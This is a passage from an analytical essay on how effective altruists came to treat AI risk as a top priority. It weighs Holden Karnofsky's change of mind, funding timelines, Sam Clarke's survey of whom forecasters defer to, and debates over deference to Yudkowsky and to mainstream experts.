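Karnofsky called his new reading of the experts' silence the most important factor up to 2015. This was mainly an inference from other people's views, but he also judged arguments himself when he read the critics of *Superintelligence* and found them unconvincing. He was not simply copying the book's admirers, because he had a specific theory about why experts were silent and it failed when he compared it with what they said.

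Some of his other reasons were technical. With reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, it looked easier to build an agent than a tool. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, produced systems whose workings people could not easily inspect, but a safe tool AI was supposed to show its reasoning. Karnofsky had known in 2012 that agents might be easier to build and that transparency might be hard to achieve, but he had thought both unlikely. Progress in machine learning directly weakened his main objection, and anyone could check this without knowing what other people believed.

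Karnofsky had also become more hopeful about projects that depend on reasoning without quick feedback. He had read about philanthropists, scientists and institutions such as Bell Labs that achieved a great deal this way, and about Jeremy Bentham, the early utilitarian who opposed slavery and the death penalty long before most people did. He considered the bias that comes from readers of history hearing more about the visionaries who were right, and did not think it explained everything he had found, but he kept no good records of the cases he had looked at.

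His growing trust in effective altruists is harder to classify. He wrote that it made him more inclined to believe their arguments about AI were careful, and that their early attention to AI was one of the biggest reasons he had come to trust them. If he trusted the community partly because of the evidence for AI risk, and then took that trust as a further reason to believe in AI risk, he counted the same evidence twice. He acknowledged that his changes of mind had influenced one another, but his account doesn't show how much double counting there was, if any.

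He also had other grounds for trust. He admired the reasoning of Carl Shulman, who had helped introduce him to these ideas, and he found that key staff at MIRI and FHI gave positive arguments for substantial probabilities, rather than merely saying that a tiny chance of an enormous disaster was enough. Open Philanthropy's own research had also led it to farm animal welfare and biosecurity, which were already popular among effective altruists. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because members of the community had affected his organisation's choice of causes "a lot", as he told MacAskill in *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*.

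Karnofsky expected readers to wonder whether his views had changed simply because he had made new friends. He thought his changing social circle was a factor, "though a relatively minor one". He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI before joining Open Philanthropy, and heard about some people's views through him. His other housemates were sympathetic to effective altruism but not closely involved, and he saw little of the community outside work.

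He may be right that friendship gave him little motive to believe, but it had a large influence on which experts he heard from. His main technical advisers on the timing of transformative AI were Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, early-career researchers whom he called "close friends I've met through GiveWell and effective altruism". Amodei and Olah later helped found the AI company Anthropic. The three advisers and three other researchers drew up a list of the main unsolved problems in AI, and Karnofsky judged that the group's views pointed to at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Friends had also told him what their colleagues in AI thought, and Steinhardt was one of his two representatives in Puerto Rico.

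In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the post that announced the new priority, Karnofsky listed the possibility of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. As a check, his staff asked 35 AI researchers they did not know well for a conversation, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and 25 agreed. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of the 25 had spent little time on the question. Karnofsky reasonably treated the result as only slight encouragement.

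Karnofsky's record is fairly good evidence that he weighed the case for himself. He had doubted it in public, he gave technical reasons specific enough to check, and he had said in advance that endorsements would move him. Musk's larger commitment came before Open Philanthropy's, but it made Karnofsky wonder whether the cause still needed more money. However, many of his friends and contacts already believed in AI risk, and he gave their judgement more weight over time. His case is best described as a mixture of independent judgement and warranted deference.

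Later agreement between Open Philanthropy and the rest of the movement should not be counted as two independent judgments. Karnofsky concluded in 2016 that he should give more weight to arguments that were attracting attention from the relevant people in effective altruism, and many of those people were watching what Open Philanthropy funded.

### How deference kept AI risk out

Herding seems more plausible as an explanation of Karnofsky's earlier disbelief than of his later belief. AI researchers' silence was strong evidence against MIRI only if many of them had studied its arguments and rejected them. For about six years, Karnofsky treated the silence as though many researchers had judged the arguments independently, but he then decided that hardly any had examined them.

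An information cascade can start with people rejecting an idea as easily as with people adopting it, and it is just as fragile either way. *Superintelligence* added few new arguments, according to Karnofsky, but it made the old ones respectable enough for experts to respond in public. He learned things from their responses that he had not learned from their silence.

The comparison with a cascade is imperfect. Researchers who feared looking unserious were protecting their reputations, which is a different mechanism, and those who had never heard of MIRI's arguments were not following anyone. Karnofsky's picture of the field also came mostly from conversations with people he knew. He did not rely only on other people's views, since he had worked out three objections of his own by 2012. But he had held back for years because he thought others were better qualified, and this kind of deference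 keeps useful evidence from being shared.

When people copy one another, popular acceptance or rejection of an idea is weak evidence about whether it is right. Some supporters of work on AI risk could apply this only to rejection. Someone who dismisses AI researchers' silence in 2010 as uninformed should be equally suspicious of agreement among effective altruists in 2020, unless there is evidence that more of them had studied the question.

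### How far to trust reasons recalled later

Karnofsky wrote his account more than a year after most of the events, and nine years after the earliest. He repeatedly adds phrases such as "as I recall", and he says his views on speculative projects are the hardest to trace. He doesn't think stubbornness or a wish to avoid low-status people kept him from changing his mind sooner, but people are poor judges of such motives in themselves, and he admits he has no good way to check.

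The posts of 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2015 are better evidence, because he wrote them before he knew how his thinking would end up. They confirm the order of events but differ from his later account in emphasis. In 2016 he said that the lack of endorsements had been a strong sign of hidden counterarguments. In the second half of the 2012 post, he lists it among the signs of a weak organisation and uses it to suggest that MIRI argued badly. His own objections to MIRI's reasoning come first and take up far more space.

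Two of Karnofsky's accounts from 2016 also give different impressions of what had held him back, and they are hard to reconcile completely. In May, he wrote that he had long considered AI risk important and neglected, and that his biggest reservation had been whether anyone could do useful work on it so early. In September, he gave most attention to the experts' silence and recalled wondering in early 2015 whether the cause was still neglected. He may have had both reservations, since someone can doubt a danger and later doubt the remedy.

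For other early movers, publication dates show when they were ready to defend a view in public, which may be long after they adopted it. Toby Ord published his full case in *The Precipice* in 2020, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten. He had been working among FHI's researchers for years, so his belief is probably much older than the book.

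### Where the other early movers came from

Many of the early movers learned about AI risk in the same few places. Shulman and Michael Vassar, a leading figure at MIRI, introduced Karnofsky to Bostrom's argument for reducing existential risk. Beckstead was already commenting on GiveWell's posts about AI in June 2010 and later worked at FHI. Open Philanthropy chose Daniel Dewey to run its AI programme. He had worked at FHI and the Future of Life Institute and been a research associate at MIRI. Ord and MacAskill helped found effective altruism in Oxford, where FHI was based.

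In 2012 Muehlhauser answered Karnofsky's criticism on behalf of MIRI. In 2016, when Karnofsky explained why transformative AI might come soon, he relied on Muehlhauser's reviews of expert surveys and of past AI forecasts. An outsider should therefore not count their readings of the forecasts as two separate opinions. The reviews may still have been excellent, and Karnofsky used them partly to point out how weak the surveys were.

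According to Campos and Schiff, MIRI and FHI produced most of the influential early articles, although only a minority of their members had a background in technical AI research. Critics have described the resulting field as a "near-monoculture". The field also influenced some AI companies. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, who was then MIRI's main donor and became DeepMind's first investor. A DeepMind founder who expressed concern about AI was therefore not a complete outsider to the field.

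Suppose an outsider lists eight early movers and guesses that the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5. By the earlier formula, their average opinion is worth that of only about 1.8 independent people (8/4.5). Even a correlation of 0.25 would give fewer than three.

Some early support was more independent. Russell was an established AI researcher before he took up the problem. Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt knew machine learning first-hand, although Karnofsky had met them through effective altruism. Karnofsky began as an opponent, so his agreement is stronger evidence than that of someone who had always expected AI to be dangerous.

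The reasons also varied somewhat. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, written for readers who want to improve the quality of the future, argues that advanced AI may be better than humans at preserving itself and its goals, so whoever influences those goals early on could affect the future for a very long time. Karnofsky's case depended much more on how soon transformative AI might arrive. But the first version of the essay dates from November 2016, two months after Karnofsky published his change of mind, so it isn't evidence that anyone reached the conclusion without his example.

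Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* also lists many public events from 2014 to 2016, including the founding of the Future of Life Institute, statements of concern by Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, the Puerto Rico conference and the founding of OpenAI. Anyone who moved towards AI risk in those years could have been responding to these events, to progress in machine learning or to other effective altruists. The dates alone fit the explanation that people responded to the same evidence about as well as the explanation that they followed one another.

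### Whether the money came first

If money, jobs and status caused the shift, beliefs should have changed after grants and job openings appeared. The table shows the two side by side. The amounts for AI from 2015 onwards are Open Philanthropy's unless the table lists another funder.

| Year | Beliefs and priorities | Money and jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | MIRI turns to the dangers of AGI | A few private donors |
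| 2012 | Karnofsky publishes his case against MIRI | GiveWell declines to recommend MIRI |
| 2014 | Karnofsky doubts that experts have good reasons for their silence | Staff begin a short investigation |
| 2015 | AI becomes a priority cause, behind biosecurity | Musk commits $10 million, Open Philanthropy adds $1.2 million |
| 2016 | AI becomes a major priority, and 80,000 Hours ranks it first | About $7.5 million in total by September |
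| 2018 | Karnofsky grows more excited about long-term causes | Good Ventures is 80,000 Hours' largest funder |
| 2022 | Members rate AI risk level with poverty | |
| 2023 | | About $46 million |
| 2024 | AI risk is a joint top priority among members | $168 million |
| 2025 | 80,000 Hours turns to AGI | $351 million |
| 2026 | | More than $1 billion expected |

Leaders came to believe AI risk was important before most of the money arrived. Karnofsky had written down his change of view about the experts by June 2014. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority cause in March 2015 and cited that decision when explaining its later grant to the Future of Life Institute's research programme. Coefficient Giving puts that grant at $1,186,000. Total funding had reached only about $7.5 million by September 2016, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*.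 Karnofsky wrote that year that he was mainly committing senior staff time, because few projects were ready for a large grant.

Karnofsky was also giving money away, so he had no need to please a funder of AI work. He did have GiveWell's followers to consider, some of whom had repeatedly asked him to evaluate MIRI. But when he did so in 2012, he advised them not to donate to it. Ambition or a wish for donors' approval is a poor explanation for that advice, and it would be odd if either had become decisive two years later.

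Dewey and Beckstead, too, were probably convinced about AI risk before Open Philanthropy hired them, since both had worked at organisations concerned with existential risk. A funder that had become convinced was recruiting people who already agreed with it. This selection would have made later agreement among the staff less informative, even if nobody ever changed an opinion to keep a job.

The order is less clear for 80,000 Hours, which began ranking AI first in 2016. In September of that year, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy was now interested in grants to help the effective altruism community grow, a change from its earlier position. Wiblin and Harris (2018) disclosed in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* that Good Ventures was 80,000 Hours' largest funder by February 2018. Heavy funding therefore probably came after the ranking. But Open Philanthropy had announced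 its own new priority in May 2016, and 80,000 Hours could have followed its judgement, or hoped for its support, before receiving any money.

From about 2018, Open Philanthropy openly used money and jobs to draw people into the field. The interview with Wiblin was partly a recruitment advertisement, and three of the vacancies were for specialists in AI risk. The organisation also gave fellowships to promising young AI researchers. Karnofsky told MacAskill that one aim was to make it widely known in the field that working on AI safety was a good career move. He was trying to change incentives, and the attempt presumably had some effect.

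He also knew that funders hear less honest disagreement. In the interview with Wiblin, he repeated a joke that philanthropists never tell a bad joke again, because everyone laughs anyway. He said he valued criticism, but that many people he dealt with didn't know this or never believed it. If potential grantees flattered him about AI risk too, he would have heard more agreement than there was.

Funding then grew for years. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* analyses 107 grants and finds that the yearly total rose by about $9.3 million a year between 2015 and 2021, after adjusting for inflation. The totals varied so much from year to year that random variation alone would produce a trend at least that strong about one time in nine. Longterm Wiki puts the 2023 total at about $46 million. The later figures in the table come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*,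 which also reports commitments of $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. These figures may not all cover the same kinds of grant, which could explain part of the jump between 2023 and 2024.

Members' support had already caught up by late 2022, before funding rose most steeply, so the hundreds of millions that followed can't explain that change. The smaller sums spent from 2016 to 2022 could partly explain it, because they paid for research posts, fellowships and the movement's growth while members' support was rising fastest. But the dates also fit the possibility that events convinced both members and funders, and the funders then spent more. The dates are strong evidence that money wasn't the original cause of leaders' support, but only weak evidence about its effect on people who joined later.

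Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, joined the organisation more than a decade ago to research global public health. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that he was "a bit skeptical" of the interest in AI. He now oversees the largest AI safety budget in philanthropy. Years among colleagues who took the risk seriously may have influenced him, but so may ten years of progress in AI. As a health specialist, he had no obvious financial reason to change his mind.

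The funder has also kept its other causes. In 2018 Karnofsky described a plan to divide its money into "buckets", each based on a different view of what matters, so that no single uncertain assumption would decide everything. One bucket might count only benefits to people alive today, and another might judge every grant by its effect on the long-run future. Spending since then fits that plan. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, about a third of it to AI. On 30 November 2026, Reid (2026) announced new commitments in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, bringing the total for GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion over three years. The 2026 share is $1 billion, close to what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI.

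Someone who wanted to agree with the main funder could therefore favour malaria work. But equal funding for the two causes does not give members equal incentives. Money for malaria mostly buys nets, medicines and their delivery in poor countries, while much of the money for AI safety pays the salaries of researchers and organisers, including many effective altruists. A student looking for a career in the movement will probably see more openings in AI than in malaria, even if the budget is split evenly.

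In 2026 the wealth of AI safety's funders also became more closely tied to AI companies. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, whose figures are partly guesses, attributes nearly three quarters of the 2025 funding it lists to Coefficient Giving. Its forecast for 2026 includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI and gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Karnofsky's former advisers Amodei and Olah, have said they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth also depends on AI.

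These donors could make it more rewarding to work on AI risk and more awkward to criticise the companies that pay for the work. But most of their money arrived after 2024, too late to explain how AI risk became a joint top priority.

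## Who defers to whom about AI

In October 2022 Sam Clarke asked readers of the EA Forum and LessWrong whose views they relied on about AI timelines (forecasts of when very advanced AI will arrive). The 91 respondents named the person they deferred to most, second most and third most, and could name themselves if they relied on their own independent impression.

Respondents named themselves and Ajeya Cotra most often, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy and had written "Bio Anchors", a long report that used the computing power of brains, among other yardsticks, to estimate when developers could afford to train a transformative AI. The next most frequently named were Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected advanced AI within a few years; Paul Christiano, who helped to pioneer the training of AI from human feedback; Yudkowsky; and Karnofsky. Each of these four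 was named about twice as often as anyone below them. The order changed only slightly when Clarke gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third.

Some of these people hold similar views because they start from similar assumptions, so Clarke also sorted the answers into clusters. One contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the Bio Anchors report, and another contained Yudkowsky and MIRI. Someone who names Cotra first and Karnofsky second is not naming two fully independent sources, because the two were colleagues and Karnofsky's public forecasts drew heavily on Cotra's report.

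The names further down the list were more varied than Clarke had expected, but Clarke suspected that some of those people were deferring to someone in the big clusters. If so, the tallies understate how much deference there was. Respondents also gave less weight than Clarke expected to surveys of AI researchers and to Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts.

Anyone who saw the survey could answer it, and people with strong views on timelines probably had more reason to. Clarke didn't ask how much weight respondents gave to each name, so a first choice could account for nearly all of someone's view or only a third of it. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much study makes an opinion independent.

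Too many respondents probably named themselves. One reader pointed out that this community admires having your own view, and suggested calling the results "Who do people claim to defer to?" One respondent could not remember their answer, but thought they might have been too eager to claim a view of their own. In fact they had some confusion, some intuitions and a good deal they had picked up from the people around them. Even when their view felt like their own, it depended a lot on Cotra having said 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo five or seven years.

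### From timelines to priorities

How highly someone ranks AI risk depends on both when they expect transformative AI and how dangerous they think it would be. Suppose Maya takes a forecaster's word that transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, and works out for herself that such AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Her estimate of the risk over that period is 5%. If the forecaster then halves the first figure, her estimate drops to 2.5%, which may still be higher than her estimate for any other catastrophe. If so, her ranking of causes stays the same, even though she relies completely on the forecaster for timelines. Another member might study timelines closely and take the danger on trust.

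Timelines matter to priorities, as they did for Karnofsky. But Clarke's respondents answered in 2022, six years after Karnofsky and 80,000 Hours had moved toward prioritizing AI, so what they did then is weak evidence about what members did in 2016.

Two personal reports address the question more directly. *Deference Culture in EA* describes frequent conversations with highly involved members who defer on the choice of cause itself, without having looked into it. A reader of Clarke's announcement recalled working through Yudkowsky's essays in 2014 and 2015. The argument about unfriendly AI had seemed to make sense, but the reader was "mostly deferring" because Yudkowsky was, in the reader's view, obviously smarter. Neither report shows how common such deference was.

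### Tracing a view to its sources

A reader can find out what a stated view is based on by listing everyone whose opinion contributed to it and each person's share. The reader then replaces each name with that person's own sources, and repeats this until only people who worked the question out themselves are left.

In the table below, ten people each predict the year advanced AI will arrive. Only Rosa and Sven have done any research. Anyone who relies on two people gives them equal weight.

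| Person | Relies on | Stated year | Rosa's share | Sven's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Own research | 2035 | 100% | 0% |
| Sven | Own research | 2055 | 0% | 100% |
| Tom | Rosa | 2035 | 100% | 0% |
| Uma | Rosa | 2035 | 100% | 0% |
| Vic | Tom | 2035 | 100% | 0% |
| Yara | Tom and Uma | 2035 | 100% | 0% |
| Wen | Sven | 2055 | 0% | 100% |
| Xan | Rosa and Sven | 2045 | 50% | 50% |
| Zoe | Xan | 2045 | 50% | 50% |
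| Abe | Vic and Xan | 2040 | 75% | 25% |

For example, half of Abe's view comes from Vic, who got everything from Tom, who got everything from Rosa. The other half comes from Xan, who averaged Rosa's and Sven's views. Rosa therefore supplies 75% of Abe's view, 50% through Vic and 25% through Xan.

The ten answers average about 2041, with 67.5% of the weight on Rosa and 32.5% on Sven. An outsider who knew the sources would average the two and get 2045. By the measure of effective opinions used earlier, the crowd's average is equivalent to about 1.8 independent opinions, slightly fewer than the two from Rosa and Sven alone, because it counts Rosa about twice as heavily as Sven for no good reason.

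Clarke's question would make this group look much more varied. The answers would include six names (Rosa, Sven, Tom, Uma, Vic and Xan), but four of those people rely on someone else. Yara would truthfully report that she had listened to two people, without knowing that both had listened to Rosa.

Revisions can reveal who defers to whom when nobody will say. If Rosa finds an error in her work and changes her answer to 2045, eight of the ten will eventually change their answers, although only she has learned anything. The test works best when only one person has the new information. If a new AI system impressed everybody at once, all ten might change their answers without deferring to anyone.

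Loops make the tracing longer but not much harder. Suppose Tom starts to rely half on Rosa and half on Vic, while Vic still relies entirely on Tom. Half of Tom's view is then Rosa's, and the other half is his own, by way of Vic. Repeatedly replacing Tom's own share with its sources raises Rosa's share from a half to three quarters, then seven eighths, and in the end all of it, although Tom believes he has consulted two people.

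Another reader of Clarke's announcement once traced an actual chain of deference. In 2018, more than a dozen people told this reader that AI would soon reach a certain capability (the reader has forgotten which). They believed it because many smart people they trusted did. When the reader asked a couple of them where the claim came from, they named Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AI did reach that capability about a year later. The dozen opinions amounted to roughly one independent opinion, though it came from someone in a good position to know.

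### The case that members deferred too much

Clarke announced the survey in the post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022). Clarke suspected that few of the people who quoted timelines had formed an independent impression, and that everyone was updating on everyone else when the knowledge all came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Such naive herding would leave people too sure of their forecasts and too slow to change them, and groups of friends would settle on a common date for no good reason. Clarke suggested that instead of saying "median 2040", people could say, for example, that they defer to Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most.

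This warning combines the claim that a few sources supply much of what people believe with the claim that members overlook this, which would turn deference into herding. The survey tallies fit the first claim but don't show the second. Someone who writes down Cotra's name knows where the view came from. To test the second claim, a researcher would have to ask members how many people they think have worked out a forecast for themselves, and compare the answers with a traced network of who defers to whom.

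One reply to Clarke went further, arguing that even members who weigh technical arguments are often deferring without knowing it. In its example, someone says that AI is a certain number of years away and gives technical reasons. The listener believes they are judging those reasons but is using them as an excuse to trust the speaker, who might also have left out the counterarguments. Clarke answered with the usual distinction between being persuaded by an argument and deferring, but that doesn't help people tell which they did, since few can say reliably whether the same reasons would have persuaded them coming from a stranger.

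Deference can also become concentrated on one expert who is no better than the others. *Dangers of deference*, written in September 2022 by a researcher who posts as TsviBT, warns that the problems of deference get worse when people choose whom to defer to by how much others already defer to that person. In a simple model of this effect, two equally good experts begin with one follower each, and every newcomer picks an existing follower at random and copies their choice. After many newcomers, every division of the followers between the two experts is equally likely, so half the time one expert ends up with more than three quarters of them. Cotra's large following is therefore poor evidence that her forecast was better than the others. Her report is better evidence, because anyone can read it and look for mistakes.

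*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), by Ben Garfinkel, is the best-known criticism of deference to a particular person. It appeared two months after Yudkowsky published an April 2022 essay that treated human extinction from AI as practically certain, so that all anyone could hope for was to "die with dignity". Garfinkel argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

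Most of the post lists predictions by Yudkowsky that Garfinkel considers dramatic and overconfident. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably wipe out humanity. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, most likely around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement making a sudden breakthrough with little computing power, whereas AI has advanced through enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and said a full list would make Yudkowsky look better.

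Garfinkel later offered some evidence that people were in fact deferring. He observed that the "dignity" essay caused a great stir without containing any substantial arguments, and he could not imagine it having nearly that effect if someone else had written it. This is about as close to an experiment as this history offers, because the community learned what a prominent person believed before it learned why. But the stir doesn't show that members changed their minds, and nobody measured how far their estimates moved. Some alarm was also reasonable, because it is informative when someone who has spent 20 years on a problem gives up hope.

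After the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that the central claim needed more support than he had given it in the post. Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone, and had developed many of the original arguments. Garfinkel had weighed a string of poor predictions against those advantages without working out which should count for more.

Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, but still thought AI might deserve more attention than any other existential risk. So a member who had copied Yudkowsky's near-certainty of catastrophe could drop it and still rank AI first.

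The researcher Richard Ngo replied that people who do original work will have mixed records, and that those who have never said anything bold have no failed predictions for critics to find. He also pointed out that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, which he thought was better evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement than anything on Garfinkel's list. But it is evidence only if they moved for their own reasons. If they moved because they trusted Yudkowsky, their agreement just repeats his opinion, and counting it in his favour is the same mistake Tom makes when he listens to Vic.

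Another of Ngo's objections is harder to dismiss. Some people publicly state their independent impressions, while others state beliefs they have already adjusted toward everyone else's. The second group will usually look better calibrated, so members who choose whom to trust by calibration will end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring, and ignoring the few who supply new ideas.

Ngo therefore recommended using Yudkowsky's ideas but discounting his confidence. Suppose a project's value depends on whether Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims. He gives them a 90% chance, and everybody else gives them 10%. Halving his confidence to 45% and giving it 30% of the weight yields a combined estimate of 20.5% (0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%). That is about double everybody else's estimate, and in a field this uncertain, doubling a project's value seldom changes whether someone funds it.

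Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, thought the borrowed numbers could matter far more than that. If AI has a 99.99% chance of destroying humanity, preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one future in 10,000, compared with half of futures if the chance is 50%. A funder who copied the higher figure would have reason to move almost all biosecurity money into AI, though Ngo replied that the funder should also copy Yudkowsky's low opinion of what money can achieve in AI. In Shah's example, excessive deference affects the choice between causes, but mainly for people who already care most about human extinction. The example does much less to explain why someone moved from malaria to AI.

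In November 2025 TsviBT returned to the subject on LessWrong. When people asked him in 2016 why he was working on decision theory, he would explain how it might help control an AI's values. He now wishes he had said that he worked on it mainly because Yudkowsky did, and also because it seemed interesting and he knew some mathematics. He thinks the whole field made a correlated mistake by following Yudkowsky into technical research and neglecting to persuade the world not to build AGI. He also suspects that there is less consensus on AGI within a decade than there appears to be, and would like people to say whose forecast they are relying on so that critics know whom to answer.

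Wei Dai, a long-standing member of the forum, replied that some of these strategic mistakes had been visible at the time. He argued that people who meant to spend their careers on the problem could have studied the strategic questions first and deferred much less. TsviBT answered that each of those questions could take a career to study, and that a young person can choose only which ones to stop deferring on first. His follow-up, *Tools for deferring gracefully*, recommends letting people defer as long as they say they are deferring.

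TsviBT's admission is unusually good evidence. He names the person he followed, the admission does him no credit, and his reasons would have sounded independent to anyone who asked him in 2016. However, it concerns how to work on AI risk rather than whether to work on it.

### The case for trusting the movement's judgement

Nobody in these debates thinks people can do without deference. Cotton-Barratt argues that, on most questions, some person or group would judge better than we do if they knew what we know, so people should defer when they mainly want an accurate answer and can spare the effort to get that better judgement. He sees no good alternative to basing many of our beliefs on chains of deference, because nobody can master enough subjects even to identify the experts in all of them.

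One reader replied to Cotton-Barratt that effective altruism is "surprisingly healthy" as a community of this kind. The reader argued that newcomers defer to people of higher standing, while people at the top gain more by being original than by agreeing. If opinions pass mostly from the top down, they rarely return to the people they came from and get counted again. Smart and conscientious people can also rise quickly enough to be heard, the reader added. Cotton-Barratt agreed that the movement does better than most communities, but thought it fell well short of the ideal.

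The forecasts partly support this, since Cotra and Kokotajlo gave such different dates that they cannot simply have been copying each other. But one-way deference only prevents people from deferring to each other in a circle. The table of ten people has no such circles, and everyone in it still depends on Rosa and Sven. The leading figures also disagreed much more about dates and odds than about whether the danger deserved serious work, which is the question that matters most for choosing a cause.

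Trammell, whose model of sceptics and enthusiasts appeared earlier, offers a more careful defence. He at first thought that effective altruists should trust one another no more than they trust outsiders on disputed questions, since otherwise they would build an echo chamber. He came to think this too strict, because people who follow the movement closely can sometimes tell that a belief came from research, while outsiders could find this out only with some effort.

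Trammell argues, however, that members shouldn't simply dismiss outsiders. Some people discount Mark Zuckerberg's doubts about AI risk because Yudkowsky has studied the question far more. But Zuckerberg remains unconvinced even though he knows that Yudkowsky is worried. The more of an expert we take Yudkowsky to be, the more it should count that someone heard his opinion and didn't change their mind. One commenter objected that effective altruists are temperamentally open to ideas that sound like science fiction, and that the last decade had borne them out. Trammell replied that outsiders can see the same track record, and that members need some reason to think they are interpreting it better.

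Trammell's argument depends on insiders being able to tell whether a member's view comes from research or inclination. In effective altruism they can partly do this, because many members who now favour longtermist causes started with global poverty. But people can also change their minds without doing research. In Trammell's model, a sceptic who starts at 1/3 and announces 1/2 after doing research has found evidence that doubles the odds. If a second sceptic moves to 1/2 just from hearing this, a listener who counts both as researchers will double the odds twice and arrive at 2/3. Members who switched from malaria to AI therefore support Trammell's argument only to the extent that they researched AI risk themselves, and the membership surveys didn't include a question about that.

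*Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics* is an essay by a blogger who now works for Forethought, a research organisation close to the movement. The blogger used to wonder whether ideas such as AI risk had spread for "mimetic reasons", meaning that people copied them, rather than because they were accurate, but stopped worrying after getting to know prominent members. MacAskill immediately raised strong objections to arguments the blogger had considered for days. *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's book on longtermism, took more than ten years of full-time work in total, and many people checked its arguments. The blogger therefore recommends treating what MacAskill or Ord says in a talk as an expert's considered conclusion.

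A few careful leaders can provide stronger evidence than a larger group of less reliable people. If someone has an 80% chance of judging a claim correctly, their "yes" multiplies the odds that it is true by four. If two such people independently say yes, the odds are multiplied by 16, compared with 7.6 for the five less reliable checkers in the earlier example. But MacAskill and Ord founded a movement together and have discussed these questions for years. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the factor is closer to four.

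The essay's evidence also comes mostly from personal acquaintance, and its author works inside the movement. Being clever and meticulous in conversation is a good sign, but it is not a record of accurate forecasts. The essay describes a community whose leaders "shape beliefs" and whose members do well to trust them. This defends deference as warranted, but it gives no reason to think that most members weighed the evidence separately. It also leaves open whether members came to trust these leaders because the leaders were careful or because everyone else trusted them.

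### Members who distrust mainstream experts

Effective altruism is a deferential movement, but its members on the whole don't want to defer to recognised authorities. In 2022 the *EA Survey* team began asking whether the community "should defer to mainstream experts on most topics" or embrace contrarian views. That year, 23% agreed with deferring and 46% disagreed. By 2024 average agreement had dropped by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss report that people who gave AI risk a high priority were also more likely to reject deferring to mainstream experts, a result that Ballan also highlights.

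This result could reflect either independent thinking or deference. People who think for themselves will sometimes disagree with experts, and in the movement's early years few experts shared its concern about AI. But a member who has never examined the question and simply trusts Yudkowsky would also have to reject the statement to be consistent. The only alternative to mainstream experts in the statement is contrarian views, and for many years the movement's leading thinkers on AI were contrarians.

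Suppose that 70% of independent thinkers who favour AI would reject the statement, and that 70% of followers would too. Learning that a member rejected it would then not change the odds that the member is an independent thinker rather than a follower. The real rates may differ, but there is no obvious reason to expect a large gap, and it is not clear which group would reject the statement more often.

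The causation could also run the other way, with concern about AI reducing trust in experts. A member who decides that AI is dangerous while most experts are unconcerned may conclude that experts are less reliable than people think. Karnofsky's trust in the community grew partly because it had taken AI seriously early, and other members may have lost some trust in mainstream experts for the same reason.

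Outside critics see a risk in this attitude. *Epistemics Part 1 Introduction*, from the blog Reflective Altruism, points out that many of the movement's standard texts were written by people without advanced degrees in the relevant field, many of them young and with few academic publications. It asks whether members should defer more to traditional scholarship than to such texts. This concern applies less to AI timelines than to philosophy or economics, because no established discipline has a good record of forecasting AI timelines. Clarke was pleased that respondents gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers, since many of the researchers had given inconsistent answers and forecasting AGI isn't their job.

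Rejecting experts can also be a way of following the group, which one of Clarke's readers called "anti-deference". When a well-known critic such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that current systems cannot lead to AGI, and nobody in AI safety takes him seriously, members may respond by expecting AGI even sooner. Their beliefs would still depend on who is speaking, as they do when people defer. The same reader thought that members ignored whole fields, such as evolutionary psychology and the history of technology, because few people in them had ties to the movement.

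On average, respondents in 2024 somewhat agreed that they had learned a lot from effective altruists who prioritise different causes. This is evidence against the idea that members listen only to people who share their priorities, but the survey team didn't ask whether "learned" meant hearing a good argument or adopting a trusted person's conclusion. Two further questions would distinguish independent thinkers from followers much better than the one about mainstream experts. The team could ask how far members would lower their estimate of AI risk if most AI researchers outside the movement rejected the danger, and how far they would lower it if the three people they trust most did. Members who would lower it only slightly in the first case but a lot in the second are deferring to the people they trust, whatever they think of experts.

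## Whether the conclusion survived new arguments and shocks

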